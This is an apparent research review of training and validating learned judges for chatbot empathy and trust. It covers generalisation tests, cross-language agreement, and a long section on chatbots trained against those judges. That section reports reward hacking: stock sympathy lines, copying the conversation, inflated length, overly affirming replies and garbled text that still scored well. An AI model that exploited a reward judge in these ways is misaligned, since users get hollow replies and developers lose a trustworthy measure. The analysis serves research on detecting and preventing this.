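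A constant drop would not change how chatbots rank, but the drop was not constant. The effects came mainly from replies that emphasised sharing the person's feelings and caring about them, so a label can change which reply people prefer:

| Reply | Mira's rating if she thinks a person wrote it | Mira's rating if she knows a chatbot wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| "I feel for you. I'd be awake all night too." | 8 | 5 |
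| "That sounds stressful. Shall we practise the salary question?" | 7 | 6.5 |

These numbers are invented, but they show how a judge trained on conversations between people could steer a chatbot towards the first reply, even though users who know they are talking to a chatbot would prefer the second. Lay readers and experts could make the same mistake if they don't know that a chatbot wrote the replies. A developer should therefore collect ratings under the conditions of real use, which normally means that raters know they are dealing with a chatbot.

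## Whether the judge stays accurate on new systems and new users

Developers mostly want a judge that works for chatbots built after the ratings were collected and for users who gave no ratings. Yoshida and colleagues tested their judge on 160 dialogues from the same collection as its training data. This test measures how well the judge handles new conversations, but the people and chatbots in those conversations may also appear in the training data.

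### What a random split leaves in both halves

The collection comes from an experiment, described by Sugiyama and colleagues, in which 32 crowdworkers each talked once with each of the 25 chatbots. If a researcher puts a random 80% of those 800 dialogues in the training set, a typical test dialogue has about 25 training dialogues with the same chatbot and 19 with the same worker. The judge could learn that a chatbot that often uses a certain phrase usually gets low ratings, or that a worker who types in a certain way gives high ones. Learning either pattern would raise its test correlation without helping it on a new chatbot or user.

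The reports on the judge do not rule out that it recognised chatbots or workers. Recognising a chatbot could have helped it predict scores, because average Trust ranged from 2.22 to 6.00 across the six chatbots in the main comparison. The reports use a later version of the collection with 1,600 dialogues, so the overlap in chatbots and workers may differ from that in the original 800.

Some of what a judge learns from one chatbot applies to others. If users distrust a chatbot because it repeats itself, they will probably distrust the next one that does so too. But the judge can lose accuracy on new systems if it relies on cues that happen to identify one chatbot and don't predict users' impressions of others.

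A rough calculation limits how much recognition could explain. A judge that knew only which chatbot was talking, and always gave that chatbot's average rating, would reach a correlation of

√(B / (B + W))

where B is the variance of the chatbots' averages and W the variance of ratings for the same chatbot. For Trust, B is about 2.0 across the six chatbots. If ratings of one chatbot have a standard deviation of 2 points, W is 4 and the correlation is 0.58. To reach the judge's 0.89 this way, the standard deviation would have to be only about 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 10, which is hard to believe. A judge that also recognised each worker's general generosity could get to 0.89 if generosity accounted for about 70% of the remaining variation. That seems high too. Recognition is therefore unlikely to be the whole story, but it could be a good part of it.

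### High agreement across chatbots and none within them

In this invented example, a judge scores four dialogues from each of three chatbots:

| Chatbot | Users' trust ratings | Judge's scores | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 3, 3 | 1, 3, 1, 3 | 0 |
| B | 4, 4, 6, 6 | 4, 6, 4, 6 | 0 |
| C | 7, 7, 9, 9 | 7, 9, 7, 9 | 0 |
| All twelve dialogues | | | 0.91 |

The judge correctly rates C above A, but its scores don't identify which conversations with C went badly, so a developer who trained C on them would be rewarding noise.

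Real data are usually less extreme. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) compares several ways of calculating the correlation between automatic measures of translation quality and human ratings. For one measure of English-to-German translation, the correlation was 0.57 when all systems' translations were pooled and 0.54 when calculated within each system, so a pooled figure is not always inflated. Contreras found a larger difference when a panel of language models judged how cautious other models' replies were. The panel's correlation with people was 0.60 for single replies and 0.78 for the averages of 25 models. Averaging cancels random errors, so the rise doesn't show that the panel recognised the models, but the relevant figure for someone scoring single replies is still 0.60.

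### Recognising the rater

There is direct evidence that a judge does better when it knows the rater. *Rethinking Response Evaluation from Interlocutor's Eye for Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (Tsuta, Yoshinaga and colleagues, 2024) used 60 Japanese conversations in which a hidden person played the dialogue system. The participants and five outsiders rated each of the system's utterances from 1 to 7. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model, on the earlier part of every conversation and tested it on the end, so every rater appeared in both the training and test data.

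| Ratings used for training | Correlation with participants' ratings, rater unmarked | Rater marked |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders' average | 0.141 | 0.142 |
| Participants' own | 0.166 | 0.496 |

Adding a marker that identified the participant tripled the correlation. Each participant had only one conversation, so the marker also identified the conversation. Some of the gain may therefore reflect how well that particular conversation was going.

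BERT's result without the marker is somewhat reassuring about the Japanese impression judge, which also received no marker. BERT had seen the same participants' writing during training and could in principle have identified them from it, but it reached only 0.166. A model with 7 billion parameters might be better at recognizing a person's writing style, though.

A model's knowledge of a person may not carry over to new conversation partners either. In a second experiment, Tsuta and colleagues trained a model on human conversations on X, formerly Twitter, to predict whether a user would reply again, and compared its predictions with two people's ratings of how willing they were to reply. When the replies being judged were written by humans, telling the model which user it was predicting for raised the correlation from 0.646 to 0.720 for one person and from 0.578 to 0.582 for the other. When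 chatbots wrote the replies, the correlation fell from 0.401 to 0.364 for the first person and from 0.156 to 0.072 for the second.

### Tests that hold out chatbots, raters or both

A researcher can remove the overlap by choosing the test dialogues differently. With the original 25 chatbots and 32 workers, the options look like this:

| Held out for the test | Training dialogues | Test dialogues | Unused |
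|---|---|---|---|
| A random fifth of the dialogues | 640 | 160 | 0 |
| Five whole chatbots | 640 | 160 | 0 |
| Eight whole workers | 600 | 200 | 0 |
| Five chatbots and eight workers | 480 | 40 | 280 |

In the strictest version, the researcher tests the judge only on conversations between a new chatbot and a new worker, and discards those in which just one of them is new. Each round tests 40 dialogues, which give only a very rough correlation, but by rotating through five groups of chatbots and four groups of workers, the researcher can test all 800 dialogues in 20 rounds. Each round leaves 480 dialogues for training. The random split should also use 480, because a judge trained on less data would do worse even if the chatbots and workers were familiar.

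New workers can still resemble the old ones. *From Empathy to Personalized Empathy* (2026) uses a stricter test. It groups users by personality and tests on users whose type of profile was absent from training. The Japanese chatbots are also similar to one another, because Sugiyama and colleagues built them all from the same family of models, none with more than 1.6 billion parameters. Even a perfect result on five held-out chatbots would be weak evidence that the judge is accurate on a much stronger modern one.

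Holding out an entire data set is a harder test. Pieper and Voran (2026), in *Unseen but not Unknown*, propose a way to do this for models that predict how good a speech recording sounds. For each data set, they train one model on that set alone, one on all nine sets, and one on the other eight. The cost of never having seen the set is

concealment gap = |r(all nine)| − |r(the other eight)|

where each r is the correlation with listeners' ratings on the set's test recordings. Their largest model lost very little on a set of telephone calls, with a correlation of 0.83 when trained on that set alone and 0.81 when it had never seen it. An older, smaller model did very poorly on unseen sets. Good transfer is possible, then, but a high score on familiar data doesn't guarantee it.

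### The DSTC12 competition

The competition Mendonça and colleagues ran for the 2025 Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC12) partly tested judges on new systems, since three of the six chatbots in its final test were absent from the development data. The development data had 185 dialogues with chatbots from early 2023 and early 2024, including GPT-3 and BlenderBot 3. The 120 test dialogues came from late 2024. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude appeared in both sets, while Mistral, Llama 3 and a model from Cohere appeared only in the test. Undergraduates chatted for about fifteen turns on topics such as finding an apartment or something that was bothering them, then filled in a survey. Eight students took part in the first batch of development dialogues, four in the second and six in the test.

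Eleven teams registered for the track, which allowed only open models with fewer than 13 billion parameters, but just two entered this part. The table shows the Spearman correlations for the organisers' baseline and each team's one entry in the official results.

| Dimension | Baseline | Team 1 | Team 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.06 | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| Trust | −0.11 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Skill | −0.10 | −0.22 | −0.11 |
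| Talent | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Capability | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Relevance | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Non-repetition | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Proactivity | −0.02 | −0.15 | 0.02 |
| Curiosity | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| Overall | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Average, ignoring signs | 0.168 | 0.150 | 0.136 |

All three are prompted models. With 120 dialogues, a correlation has to be beyond about ±0.18 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Only 10 of the 30 correlations are, and none of those is for Empathy, although Mendonça and colleagues describe most of the 30 as statistically significant. The models' scores roughly reflected whether a student had liked the conversation, but little else.

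The organisers found it strange that every automatic judge rated Mistral above the other chatbots, while the students ranked it significantly lower.

### Why the Orange team's correlations fell

Team 1, Elizabeth and colleagues from the telecoms company Orange, submitted four entries: a prompted model, a regression model, a classifier, and a hybrid that used prompting or regression for each dimension, mostly whichever had done better in validation.

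| Entry | Validation, ignoring signs | Test, ignoring signs | Test, keeping signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Regression | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Classification | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Hybrid | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

With the signs kept, the regression model did about as well as the baseline, which averages 0.12, and reached 0.17 on Empathy and 0.20 on Trust. The official table therefore makes training look less effective than it was.

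Correlations still fell steeply from validation to test, mostly on four dimensions. On relevance, non-repetition, proactivity and curiosity, the regression model's correlations were between 0.68 and 0.79 in validation but between −0.10 and 0.14 on the test. Overfitting and the changed rating scales may both have contributed, but so may an error in the development data. Elizabeth and colleagues report that the development ratings for these four dimensions ran from 0 to 100, yet most lay between 6 and 10. Probably one batch of students answered on a scale up to 100 and the other on a scale up to 10, and nobody converted the scores.

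If so, a model could do very well in validation by recognising which batch a dialogue came from, for instance by the chatbot's style. This would not help on the test data, which came from a single batch. The other results fit this explanation. On these four dimensions, the classifier also scored well in validation (0.65 to 0.71), while the prompted model, which had almost no chance to learn about the batches, scored between −0.02 and 0.19. On Trust, where the development ratings ran only from 0 to 5, the regression model's validation correlation was −0.02. The team could check this explanation by recalculating the validation correlations within each batch.

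Pieper and Voran describe a milder form of the same problem. A recording that averages 3.0 in one listening experiment may average 3.8 in another, because the listeners and the other recordings differ. To address this, they use a small add-on that learns how each data set's scale maps onto a common one. The add-on has about 1,000 parameters, and it improved a model of 94 million parameters on seven of nine data sets. Anyone who combines dialogue ratings from several studies could try it.

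### Weighing the explanations for the low scores

Small models are probably not the main reason. Yoshida and colleagues' larger judge would have met the size limit, and it reached 0.85 on its empathy item when it had enough labels from the same collection. Larger prompted models can also do well. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026) reports agreement with trained lay raters of 0.60 to 0.75 on four aspects of empathy and 0.81 on rapport, where 1 is perfect. But several trained people rated each passage in that study, so better labels may explain the results as much as the model does.

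Each dialogue has only one rating, so the labels are noisy, but the noise would have to be extreme to explain a correlation of 0.06 by itself. By the square-root rule, a perfect judge would score that low only if the ratings' reliability were below 0.004. The same students' overall ratings could be predicted with correlations of 0.31 to 0.38. A more realistic concern is that six students supplied all the test ratings, about 20 each, so one strict student could distort the order. Subtracting each student's average before calculating the correlation would remove that effect.

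The changed scales can explain only part of the failure. They may have harmed the training of the regression model and the classifier, but the baseline was not trained on these ratings. Converting every test rating to another scale would also leave a Spearman correlation unchanged.

New chatbots are the best-supported explanation for the drop. Chatbots' replies averaged 193 words in the test, compared with 130 in the development data, and the organisers think Mistral probably caused much of the drop. One misjudged chatbot can greatly lower the correlation. If a judge ranks six chatbots exactly as people do, except that it puts people's least favourite first, the correlation between the two rankings falls from 1 to 0.14. Mendonça and colleagues could test their explanation by leaving out the Mistral dialogues and recalculating.

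A difference in the questions may also have contributed. The baseline's prompt defined skill as "providing accurate and relevant information", while the students said only whether the chatbot seemed skilled.

### Judges trained on older chatbots

In a controlled study, *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges to pick which of two answers to a question was correct. The training answers came from older, weaker language models, and the test answers included ones from newer, stronger models. On competition mathematics, every judge was less accurate on the newer answers.

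Newer models' mistakes may be harder to spot. To separate this from the effect of outdated training data, the researchers trained the same judges on newer answers and gave them the same test. This always helped, by up to 7.6 percentage points, so outdated data was part of the problem. Updating an old judge with newer answers worked nearly as well as training one from scratch for two of the three models. Judges trained on newer answers lost little accuracy on older ones, and sometimes improved.

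The loss of accuracy may be quite different for empathy than for mathematics, because impressions have no correct answers. It could be larger, because users' expectations change as chatbots do. Someone who found a chatbot impressively attentive in 2021 might find the same replies dull now. A developer can measure the loss by collecting a few new ratings for each new chatbot, and can use the same ratings to update the judge.

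### Other languages and cultures

Yoshida and colleagues trained and tested their judge in Japanese. Evidence from prompted judges suggests caution about using any judge in another language. In *SPLIT*, Chorna (2026) had three chatbots answer 500 messages about stress, panic, loneliness, displacement and tension, in English and Ukrainian. A jury of GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored the replies from 1 to 5, and a native Ukrainian speaker with excellent English scored 300 of them. The table shows average empathy scores.

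| Chatbot | Human, English | Human, Ukrainian | Jury, English | Jury, Ukrainian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.14 | 3.56 | 3.58 | 3.57 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 3.44 | 2.72 | 3.49 | 3.39 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.70 | 2.58 | 3.62 | 3.38 |

The human rater scored Llama more than a point lower in Ukrainian and found stiff phrasing and translated clichés in its replies. The jury lowered Llama's score by only a quarter of a point. It ranked the three chatbots in the same order as the rater in Ukrainian, but its gap between best and worst was a fifth as large. On single replies, the jury's scores correlated with the rater's at 0.198 for empathy and −0.095 for how well the reply suited the user's culture.

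The study had only one human rater, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement reflects that person's taste. DeepSeek scored higher in Ukrainian than in English. A native speaker might judge Ukrainian more strictly, but that would have lowered all three chatbots' scores.

Broader studies also find weak agreement. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) cites work by Fu and Liu on five judges in 25 languages, in which agreement beyond chance averaged about 0.3 and was lower for languages with little training data. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes a study of Indian languages in which a model's agreement with people was 0.49 when it compared two replies and 0.31 when it scored one at a time. Agreement was especially low for Bengali. However, the model and people ranked whole systems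 similarly, putting about 88% of pairs in the same order. As in the invented example, a judge that ranks chatbots acceptably may still judge single replies poorly.

Translating the training data is not enough to cover another culture. In another part of DSTC12, teams built classifiers for unsafe replies. On a measure where guessing gives 0.5, the best classifier scored 0.96 on dialogues translated into several languages but 0.48 on questions about local customs and laws. The organisers suggest that fine-tuning made the models forget cultural knowledge, but their own baseline scored only 0.51, so there is little sign that the models had this knowledge before fine-tuning.

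Existing tests of reward models do not show whether they judge impressions accurately for new users. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) uses two benchmarks, one covering 23 languages and the other ten cultures. They test areas such as reasoning, translation, safety and knowledge of cultural values. A reward model could pass both and still misjudge whether a Ukrainian user felt understood. A developer would need ratings from Ukrainian users to check this.

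## What happens when a dialogue model is trained to please the judge

A judge's test set, such as the 160 Japanese dialogues that Yoshida and colleagues set aside, contains conversations from before any chatbot had trained on the judge's scores. Training is a harder test of the judge, because the chatbot keeps writing new replies and shifts towards the ones that score well. If the judge overrates some kind of reply, training tends to make the chatbot produce it more often.

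Suppose one reply in a thousand contains a stock phrase that adds three undeserved points to the score. A test with 160 replies would contain no example about 85% of the time, and a single example would barely change the correlation. One PPO run by Yoshida and colleagues uses 32,000 or more scores, so the phrase would appear about 32 times by chance alone, and training would make it more frequent each time it earned a high score.

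### The objective and its penalty

Training with PPO usually maximises

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where x is the conversation so far, y the chatbot's reply and r the judge's score. π is the chatbot in training and π₀ the same chatbot before training. The KL term is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the replies that the trained chatbot gives, so it is zero at the start and grows as the two drift apart. β sets how much that drift costs. If training raises a reply's probability from 0.02 to 0.20, the logarithm is 2.3, which costs 0.23 points when β is 0.1 but only 0.002 when β is 0.001.

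The objective has an exact solution, in which the probability of each reply is proportional to

π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

If two replies are equally good and were equally likely before training, but the judge overrates one by half a point, training with β = 1 makes the overrated reply about 1.6 times as likely as the other. With β = 0.1, it becomes about 148 times as likely. A small penalty gives the chatbot as much room to exploit the judge's errors as to improve.

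DPO has the same objective behind it. Suppose Mira writes that she can't sleep before her interview, and the chatbot generates two replies. Reply A is "What worries you most about it?" and reply B is "I think you'll be fine." The judge gives A 5.1 for empathy and B 5.3, so B becomes the accepted reply and A the rejected one. Training then minimises

−log σ(β · [log(π(B)/π₀(B)) − log(π(A)/π₀(A))])

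At the start, both ratios are 1, the bracket is 0 and the loss is about 0.69. An update that raises B's probability from 0.010 to 0.012 and lowers A's from 0.010 to 0.008 increases the bracket to 0.41. With β = 0.1, the loss falls to 0.67. Later updates continue in the same direction.

The formula doesn't include the margin between the judge's scores, so a pair scored 5.3 and 5.1 counts as much as a pair scored 9 and 2, even though the judge is far more likely to have ranked the close pair wrongly.

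### The training experiment of Yoshida and colleagues

Yoshida and colleagues used the larger of their two fine-tuned judges to train two open Japanese chatbots, calm2-7b-chat ("calm") and youri-7b-chat ("youri"), each with 7 billion parameters. They trained each chatbot separately on each of the twelve dimensions with two training methods, which produced 48 versions.

The dialogue model's training conversations came from a collection of 20,000 four-turn dialogues about emotional situations. The judge had been trained on 32-turn chats, each rated as a whole, so the high correlations it achieved in testing may not have carried over to these very different conversations.

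PPO went through the data twice and DPO 120 times, so a difference between their results may come partly from the amount of training.

For the human evaluation, a rater read replies to the same conversation from the original chatbot, the PPO version and the DPO version. The rater ranked them from 1 (best) to 3 by how strongly they reflected the dimension. Raters could give ties and were told to ignore naturalness. There were 100 such items per dimension and one rater for each. The table shows some of the results for calm under DPO.

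| Dimension | Judge's score, before → after | Human rank, before → after (lower is better) | Trained reply ranked at least level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic | 4.77 → 5.17 | 2.19 → 1.44 | 84% |
| Personality | 6.00 → 6.59 | 2.14 → 1.36 | 83% |
| Trust | 4.29 → 4.76 | 2.10 → 1.56 | 76% |
| Agency | 5.74 → 6.50 | 1.76 → 1.84 | 57% |
| Ease | 6.71 → 7.24 | 1.74 → 2.01 | 47% |

The last column counts ties in the trained reply's favor, so a chatbot that training had not changed would score 100%. For Empathetic, the trained reply's average rank improved by 0.75 places, even though it ranked below the original in 16 of the 100 items. No reply can gain more than two places, so the trained reply must have ranked above the original in at least 46 items. For Ease, the original ranked above the trained reply in 53 items.

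DPO raised the judge's score on every dimension for both chatbots, by about half a point on average. The human rank improved in 20 of the 24 cases, which is encouraging, particularly for empathy and trust. Of the exceptions, Ease looks most like reward hacking, because its rank worsened for youri, from 1.73 to 1.90, while the judge's score rose. This may instead have happened because the Ease item asks whether it was easy to continue the dialogue, which is hard to tell from one reply to somebody else.

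The same judge supplied the training signal and the automatic evaluation, so the rise from 4.77 to 5.17 shows that DPO raised the judge's score, which it would have done with a bad judge too. Only the human ranks are independent evidence of better replies, and for each dimension they reflect one person's taste. Nobody chatted with the trained versions, so the experiment doesn't show that they leave a better impression over a whole conversation.

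Under DPO, calm's average naturalness over the twelve dimensions rose from 2.47 to 2.74 on a five-point scale, which supports Yoshida and colleagues' claim that training made replies more natural. But youri's average fell from 2.08 to 2.04 under DPO and to 1.80 under PPO. A score of 3 means "somewhat undesirable", so most replies were still poor.

### Dull replies

Yoshida and colleagues think PPO led to dull replies such as "Yes" because the judge overrated them.

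PPO hardly changed the judge's scores, which counts against this explanation. They rose by 0.01 on average for calm and fell by 0.04 for youri. If the chatbots had found replies that the judge overrated, their scores should have gone up. Perhaps dull replies scored about as well as the ones they replaced, so the judge's reward did not discourage them. That would not be reward hacking in the strict sense, which requires a higher score.

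The rater gave Calm's PPO replies a better average rank than the original ones on all twelve dimensions, though on Agency the difference was only 0.01. Either the dull replies were a minority, or the originals were worse. The team could find out which by counting the dull replies from each version and reporting the judge's average score for them.

At least one PPO run seems to have gone wrong. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a reply is to the original chatbot. A perplexity of 22 means each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 22 equally likely ones. When youri was trained for Ease with PPO, perplexity rose from 22 to 914, while the judge's score fell from 6.60 to 6.22. A stronger penalty for diverging from the original chatbot might have prevented this.

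For calm, DPO lowered the average perplexity from about 39 to 33. Yoshida and colleagues treat lower perplexity as better fluency, but stock phrases are also easy to predict, so the DPO versions may also have become blander.

### Using training to find a metric's weaknesses

Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022) had already used training to expose weak judges in *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*. They trained the chatbot Blenderbot with scores from six automatic metrics as the only reward, ran each experiment ten times, and examined the run with the highest score. The chatbot usually ended up copying the conversation, giving one fixed reply to everything, or filling a template with words from the conversation. The table shows some results on a collection of emotional conversations.

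| Metric | What the chatbot learned to do | Its score | Score of human-written replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderLM | Always express sympathy and ask what happened | 0.333 | 0.264 |
| MAUDE | Always wish to be a child again | 0.976 | 0.942 |
| ATT | Always repeat the same garbled lines about shame | 0.731 | 0.120 |
| USR, retrieval version | Copy the conversation | 0.994 | 0.891 |
| USR, full version | Fill in a template that includes an apology | 7.24 | 7.61 |

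The full version of USR seems to resist the template, but simply copying the conversation scored 9.62 on it, well above the human replies.

The BlenderLM reply was "I'm so sorry to hear that. What happened, if you don't mind me asking?" This is a good answer to someone with bad news, but the chatbot gives it every time, even to people who have just explained what happened. A judge that scores each reply without checking the earlier ones can't detect this.

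The experiment was a deliberate search for failures, so it doesn't show how often ordinary training goes this wrong. The metrics were also older and weaker than a fine-tuned language model, and several were not trained on human ratings. But Deriu and colleagues chose metrics that correlated reasonably well with people's judgements, and those metrics still failed.

### Accurate judges that failed in training

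Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) met the same problem with much larger models in *Echo-N1*. They were building a companion chatbot with 32 billion parameters and wanted one reward for sounding human and another for empathy. When they prompted a general-purpose model to judge whether replies sounded human, the reward kept rising while the chatbot produced strange text. They saved those replies as hard test cases and trained two judges of their own.

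| Judge of human-likeness | Accuracy on the ordinary test | Accuracy on the hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Sees only the reply | 90.83% | 90.6% |
| Also sees the conversation | 89.45% | 31.3% |

The judge that sees only the reply looks like the better choice in this table, but training with it caused severe reward hacking. The chatbot learned to sound natural and ignored logical consistency, much as "Haha, same here, long day!" sounds human whatever Mira has just said. The judge that also sees the conversation worked better in training, even though it did badly on the hard cases. A judge that recognises old exploits can evidently still miss new ones.

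For empathy, Zhang and colleagues compared a 72-billion-parameter judge that outputs a number with a 32-billion-parameter generative judge that reasons before choosing between two replies. The numerical judge picked the better reply in 98.00% of test pairs and the generative judge in 93.30%, though the generative judge's test was stricter because it had to be right with the replies in both orders. When the chatbot trained on the numerical scores, its replies grew to the maximum length within a few steps. The better replies in the numerical judge's training data had usually been longer, and the judge had learned to favour length itself.

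Two changes delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. When the reward depended on beating a fixed reference reply, hacking began after about 4,000 training samples instead of 3,000. Replacing the probability of beating the reference with a yes or no also delayed it. Training on the generative judge stayed stable, but that run also used the human-likeness reward. It is unclear whether the numerical runs did, so that reward may partly explain the stability.

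In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) provide the clearest human evidence of failure. They trained a small model to predict what a person would say next in everyday conversations. Another copy of the same model judged how closely each reply matched the real one in meaning and information. During training, the reward rose to about 1.4 out of a maximum of 2, or about 1.8 when the model could reason before replying.

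Two people then compared each model's replies with the real ones in 100 conversations, without knowing which were which. The model had won 36.5% of comparisons before training, but after training on the judge's scores it won none, with or without reasoning. Its replies had become long and overly accommodating, full of needless affirmations and questions. Some repeated the previous turn word for word, and others listed several alternative replies in brackets.

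The result does not transfer directly to judges of empathy or trust, because this judge measured similarity to a real reply. The penalty for moving away from the starting model was also very small (β is given as 0.001 in one place and 0.01 in another). A judge of empathy could still fail in the same way, because repeated affirmations are an obvious way to sound empathetic.

### A separate judge for the evaluation

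The simplest precaution is to evaluate the chatbot with a judge that was not used in its training. An exploit that depends on one judge's quirks should then lose its advantage. Gandhi and colleagues report that all of their model's tricks were less effective against Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge, but they give no figures. They did not train with that judge because it was too expensive. The stronger model may have been harder to exploit, or the tricks may have worked less well because training had fitted them to a different judge.

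Leakage through training data is still possible, though. For Echo-N1, Gemini 2.5 Pro helped write the empathy judge's training pairs, supplied the reference replies, and then scored the trained chatbot in the main tests. The chatbot succeeded in 14 of 30 simulated conversations, compared with none before training, but part of that gain could come from Gemini giving higher scores to replies in its own style.

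A broader check comes from Huang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, CARE, writes a new scoring guide at each turn. The guide sets weights for three kinds of support (understanding the situation, acknowledging feelings and helping the person act) and lists criteria for each. A language model scores the reply on every criterion, and the reward is the weighted average. For someone frustrated by a leaking pipe and an unhelpful brother, the weights were 0.30, 0.25 and 0.45. One reply averaged 3.5, 2.5 and 3.5 on the three kinds, which gives

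0.30 × 3.5 + 0.25 × 2.5 + 0.45 × 3.5 = 3.25

Huang and colleagues used one small DeepSeek model as the judge during training and three others for evaluation. They added CARE to RLVER, which bases its reward on a simulated user's emotions, and compared the combination with RLVER alone and with MICA, a method for emotional-support conversations. All the chatbots started from the same 7-billion-parameter model. The table shows scores on EMPA, a test of how much a conversation helps a simulated user.

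| Chatbot | Judge: DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Judge: Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judge: GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.4 | 16.0 | 23.0 |
| RLVER | 26.1 | 14.7 | 19.2 |
| MICA | 52.1 | 28.1 | 25.4 |
| RLVER with CARE | 95.8 | 83.5 | 38.4 |

All three judges scored CARE highest, so its lead does not depend on one evaluator, but the size of its lead over MICA ranges from 13 points with GPT-5.5 to 55 with Gemini. Whether RLVER alone helped depends on the judge. DeepSeek scored the chatbot clearly higher after training, while GPT-5.5 and Gemini scored it slightly lower.

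Human raters also preferred CARE. Fifteen people with backgrounds in psychology each read 30 conversations and chose between replies from models trained with CARE, MICA and RLVER, without knowing which method produced each reply. CARE received 224 of the 435 choices (51.5%), RLVER 107 and MICA 104, excluding 15 ties. The lead is large, though the choices concern only 50 different conversations. The starting model was not among the options, so the test doesn't show whether CARE improved on it. As in the Japanese experiment, the raters judged single replies from conversations they had not taken part in.

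CARE's scoring guides were not especially accurate. On 166 pairs of replies that people had already compared, scores based on the guides were higher for the preferred reply in 59.4% of pairs, tied in 11.5% and lower in 29.1%. Excluding ties, they matched people's preferences about two-thirds of the time. Echo-N1's numerical judge was right 98% of the time, yet training with it still ruined the chatbot's replies. The test pairs differed a lot in difficulty, because Echo-N1's paired model replies with deliberately weaker ones, while CARE's came from several strong models. Even so, accuracy on existing pairs seems a poor guide to how a judge will behave in training.

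### Several judges in the reward

A developer could also train on the average of several judges. If each judge's errors have a standard deviation of s and the errors of any two judges correlate at ρ, the error of the average over k judges is

s · √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

If each judge's error has standard deviation s and any two judges' errors have correlation ρ = 0.5, averaging four judges reduces the error to 0.79s. Adding more judges cannot bring it below 0.71s, because averaging does not remove biases they share, such as a tendency to overrate long, polite replies.

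Training on several judges that each score a different quality may work better, since a reply that exploits one judge may score badly on another. Echo-N1's final reward combined empathy and human-likeness, but the published tests of the chatbot's empathy used language models as judges, so they provide no human evidence for the combination. CARE used its three large judges only to evaluate the finished chatbots, so its human result supports adaptive scoring guides, not training on several judges at once.

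### Rewards for variety

A more specific remedy for dull and repetitive replies is to reward variety directly. Zhan and colleagues tried this with two small chatbots, using their list of ten supportive tactics. They first trained the chatbots with a reward model that scored only the counselling quality of individual replies. This made the larger chatbot more repetitive. Its probability of reusing a tactic in the next reply rose from 0.57 to 0.67, while its empathy score from a separate judge rose from 3.75 to 4.62 out of 5.

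They then added a reward for changing tactics between one reply and the next:

novelty = Σ Q(k) · log(Q(k)/P(k)), summed over the ten tactics

Q(k) is the share of sentences in the current reply that use tactic k, and P(k) is the same share for the previous reply. The researchers add 0.1 to every count so that no share is zero. If both replies contain one sentence of validation and one of advice, novelty is 0. If the current reply instead contains one sentence of paraphrase and one question, novelty is about 1.6.

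With this addition, reuse fell to 0.42 and the empathy score was 4.67, about the same as when training for quality alone. The smaller chatbot's reuse rate was 0.51, no better than its original rate but still better than the 0.65 it reached when trained only for quality.

A reward for using many tactics within one reply backfired. The larger chatbot used an average of 8.8 of the ten tactics in each reply, up from 4.7 before training. That left little room to change tactics between replies, and reuse rose to 0.86. The replies' score for self-centredness also rose, from 1.08 to 4.23 out of 5. A variety reward can therefore be hacked too, depending on its exact formula.

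The human evidence for this remedy is indirect. In 69 conversations with other chatbots, users were less willing to use a chatbot again when it repeated its tactics more (correlation −0.287). This was the only significant result among eight tests, so it could be due to chance. Nobody talked with the trained chatbots. The empathy scores came from a language model that Zhan and colleagues had checked against experts. The trained chatbots also wrote each reply as the next turn in a conversation between two people, so they never had to follow up on their own earlier replies.

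### Retraining the judge and asking people again

Once a chatbot has learned to exploit a weakness in the judge, the developer can collect its new replies, have people rate them and retrain the judge with those ratings added. This gives the judge examples of the replies it currently overrates, which the original data could not contain. The chatbot then resumes training, and the cycle repeats.

The available evidence suggests that one round of retraining the judge won't be enough. After Gandhi and colleagues filtered out some of the simpler tricks and added a reward based on length, other tricks appeared. Changing the reward by hand, as they did, takes less work than retraining on new ratings and is probably less effective. None of these teams used human raters to test whether a retrained judge produces a better chatbot than the old one.

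Gandhi and colleagues improved replies without a judge by training the model directly on the real replies, which raised its win rate in human comparisons from 36.5% to 47.25%. A version that also learned which reasoning made the real replies more probable reached 49.75%, about level with real people. But this training teaches a model to talk like the people in the data, so the model won't be very empathetic if they weren't.

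New ratings from users are the most direct check on whether a remedy worked. Users should have whole conversations, because a fixed reply looks fine to someone who sees it once, and they should not know whether they are talking to the original or the trained chatbot. The judge's empathy scores rose by 0.4 points. If users' ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, a developer would need about 390 conversations with each chatbot for an 80% chance of detecting a gain of that size. At the 300 yen per conversation that Sugiyama and colleagues paid, this would cost roughly 235,000 yen. Testing all 48 trained versions this way would cost more than five million yen, so a developer would probably use automatic scores to choose a few candidates and pay people to compare those.
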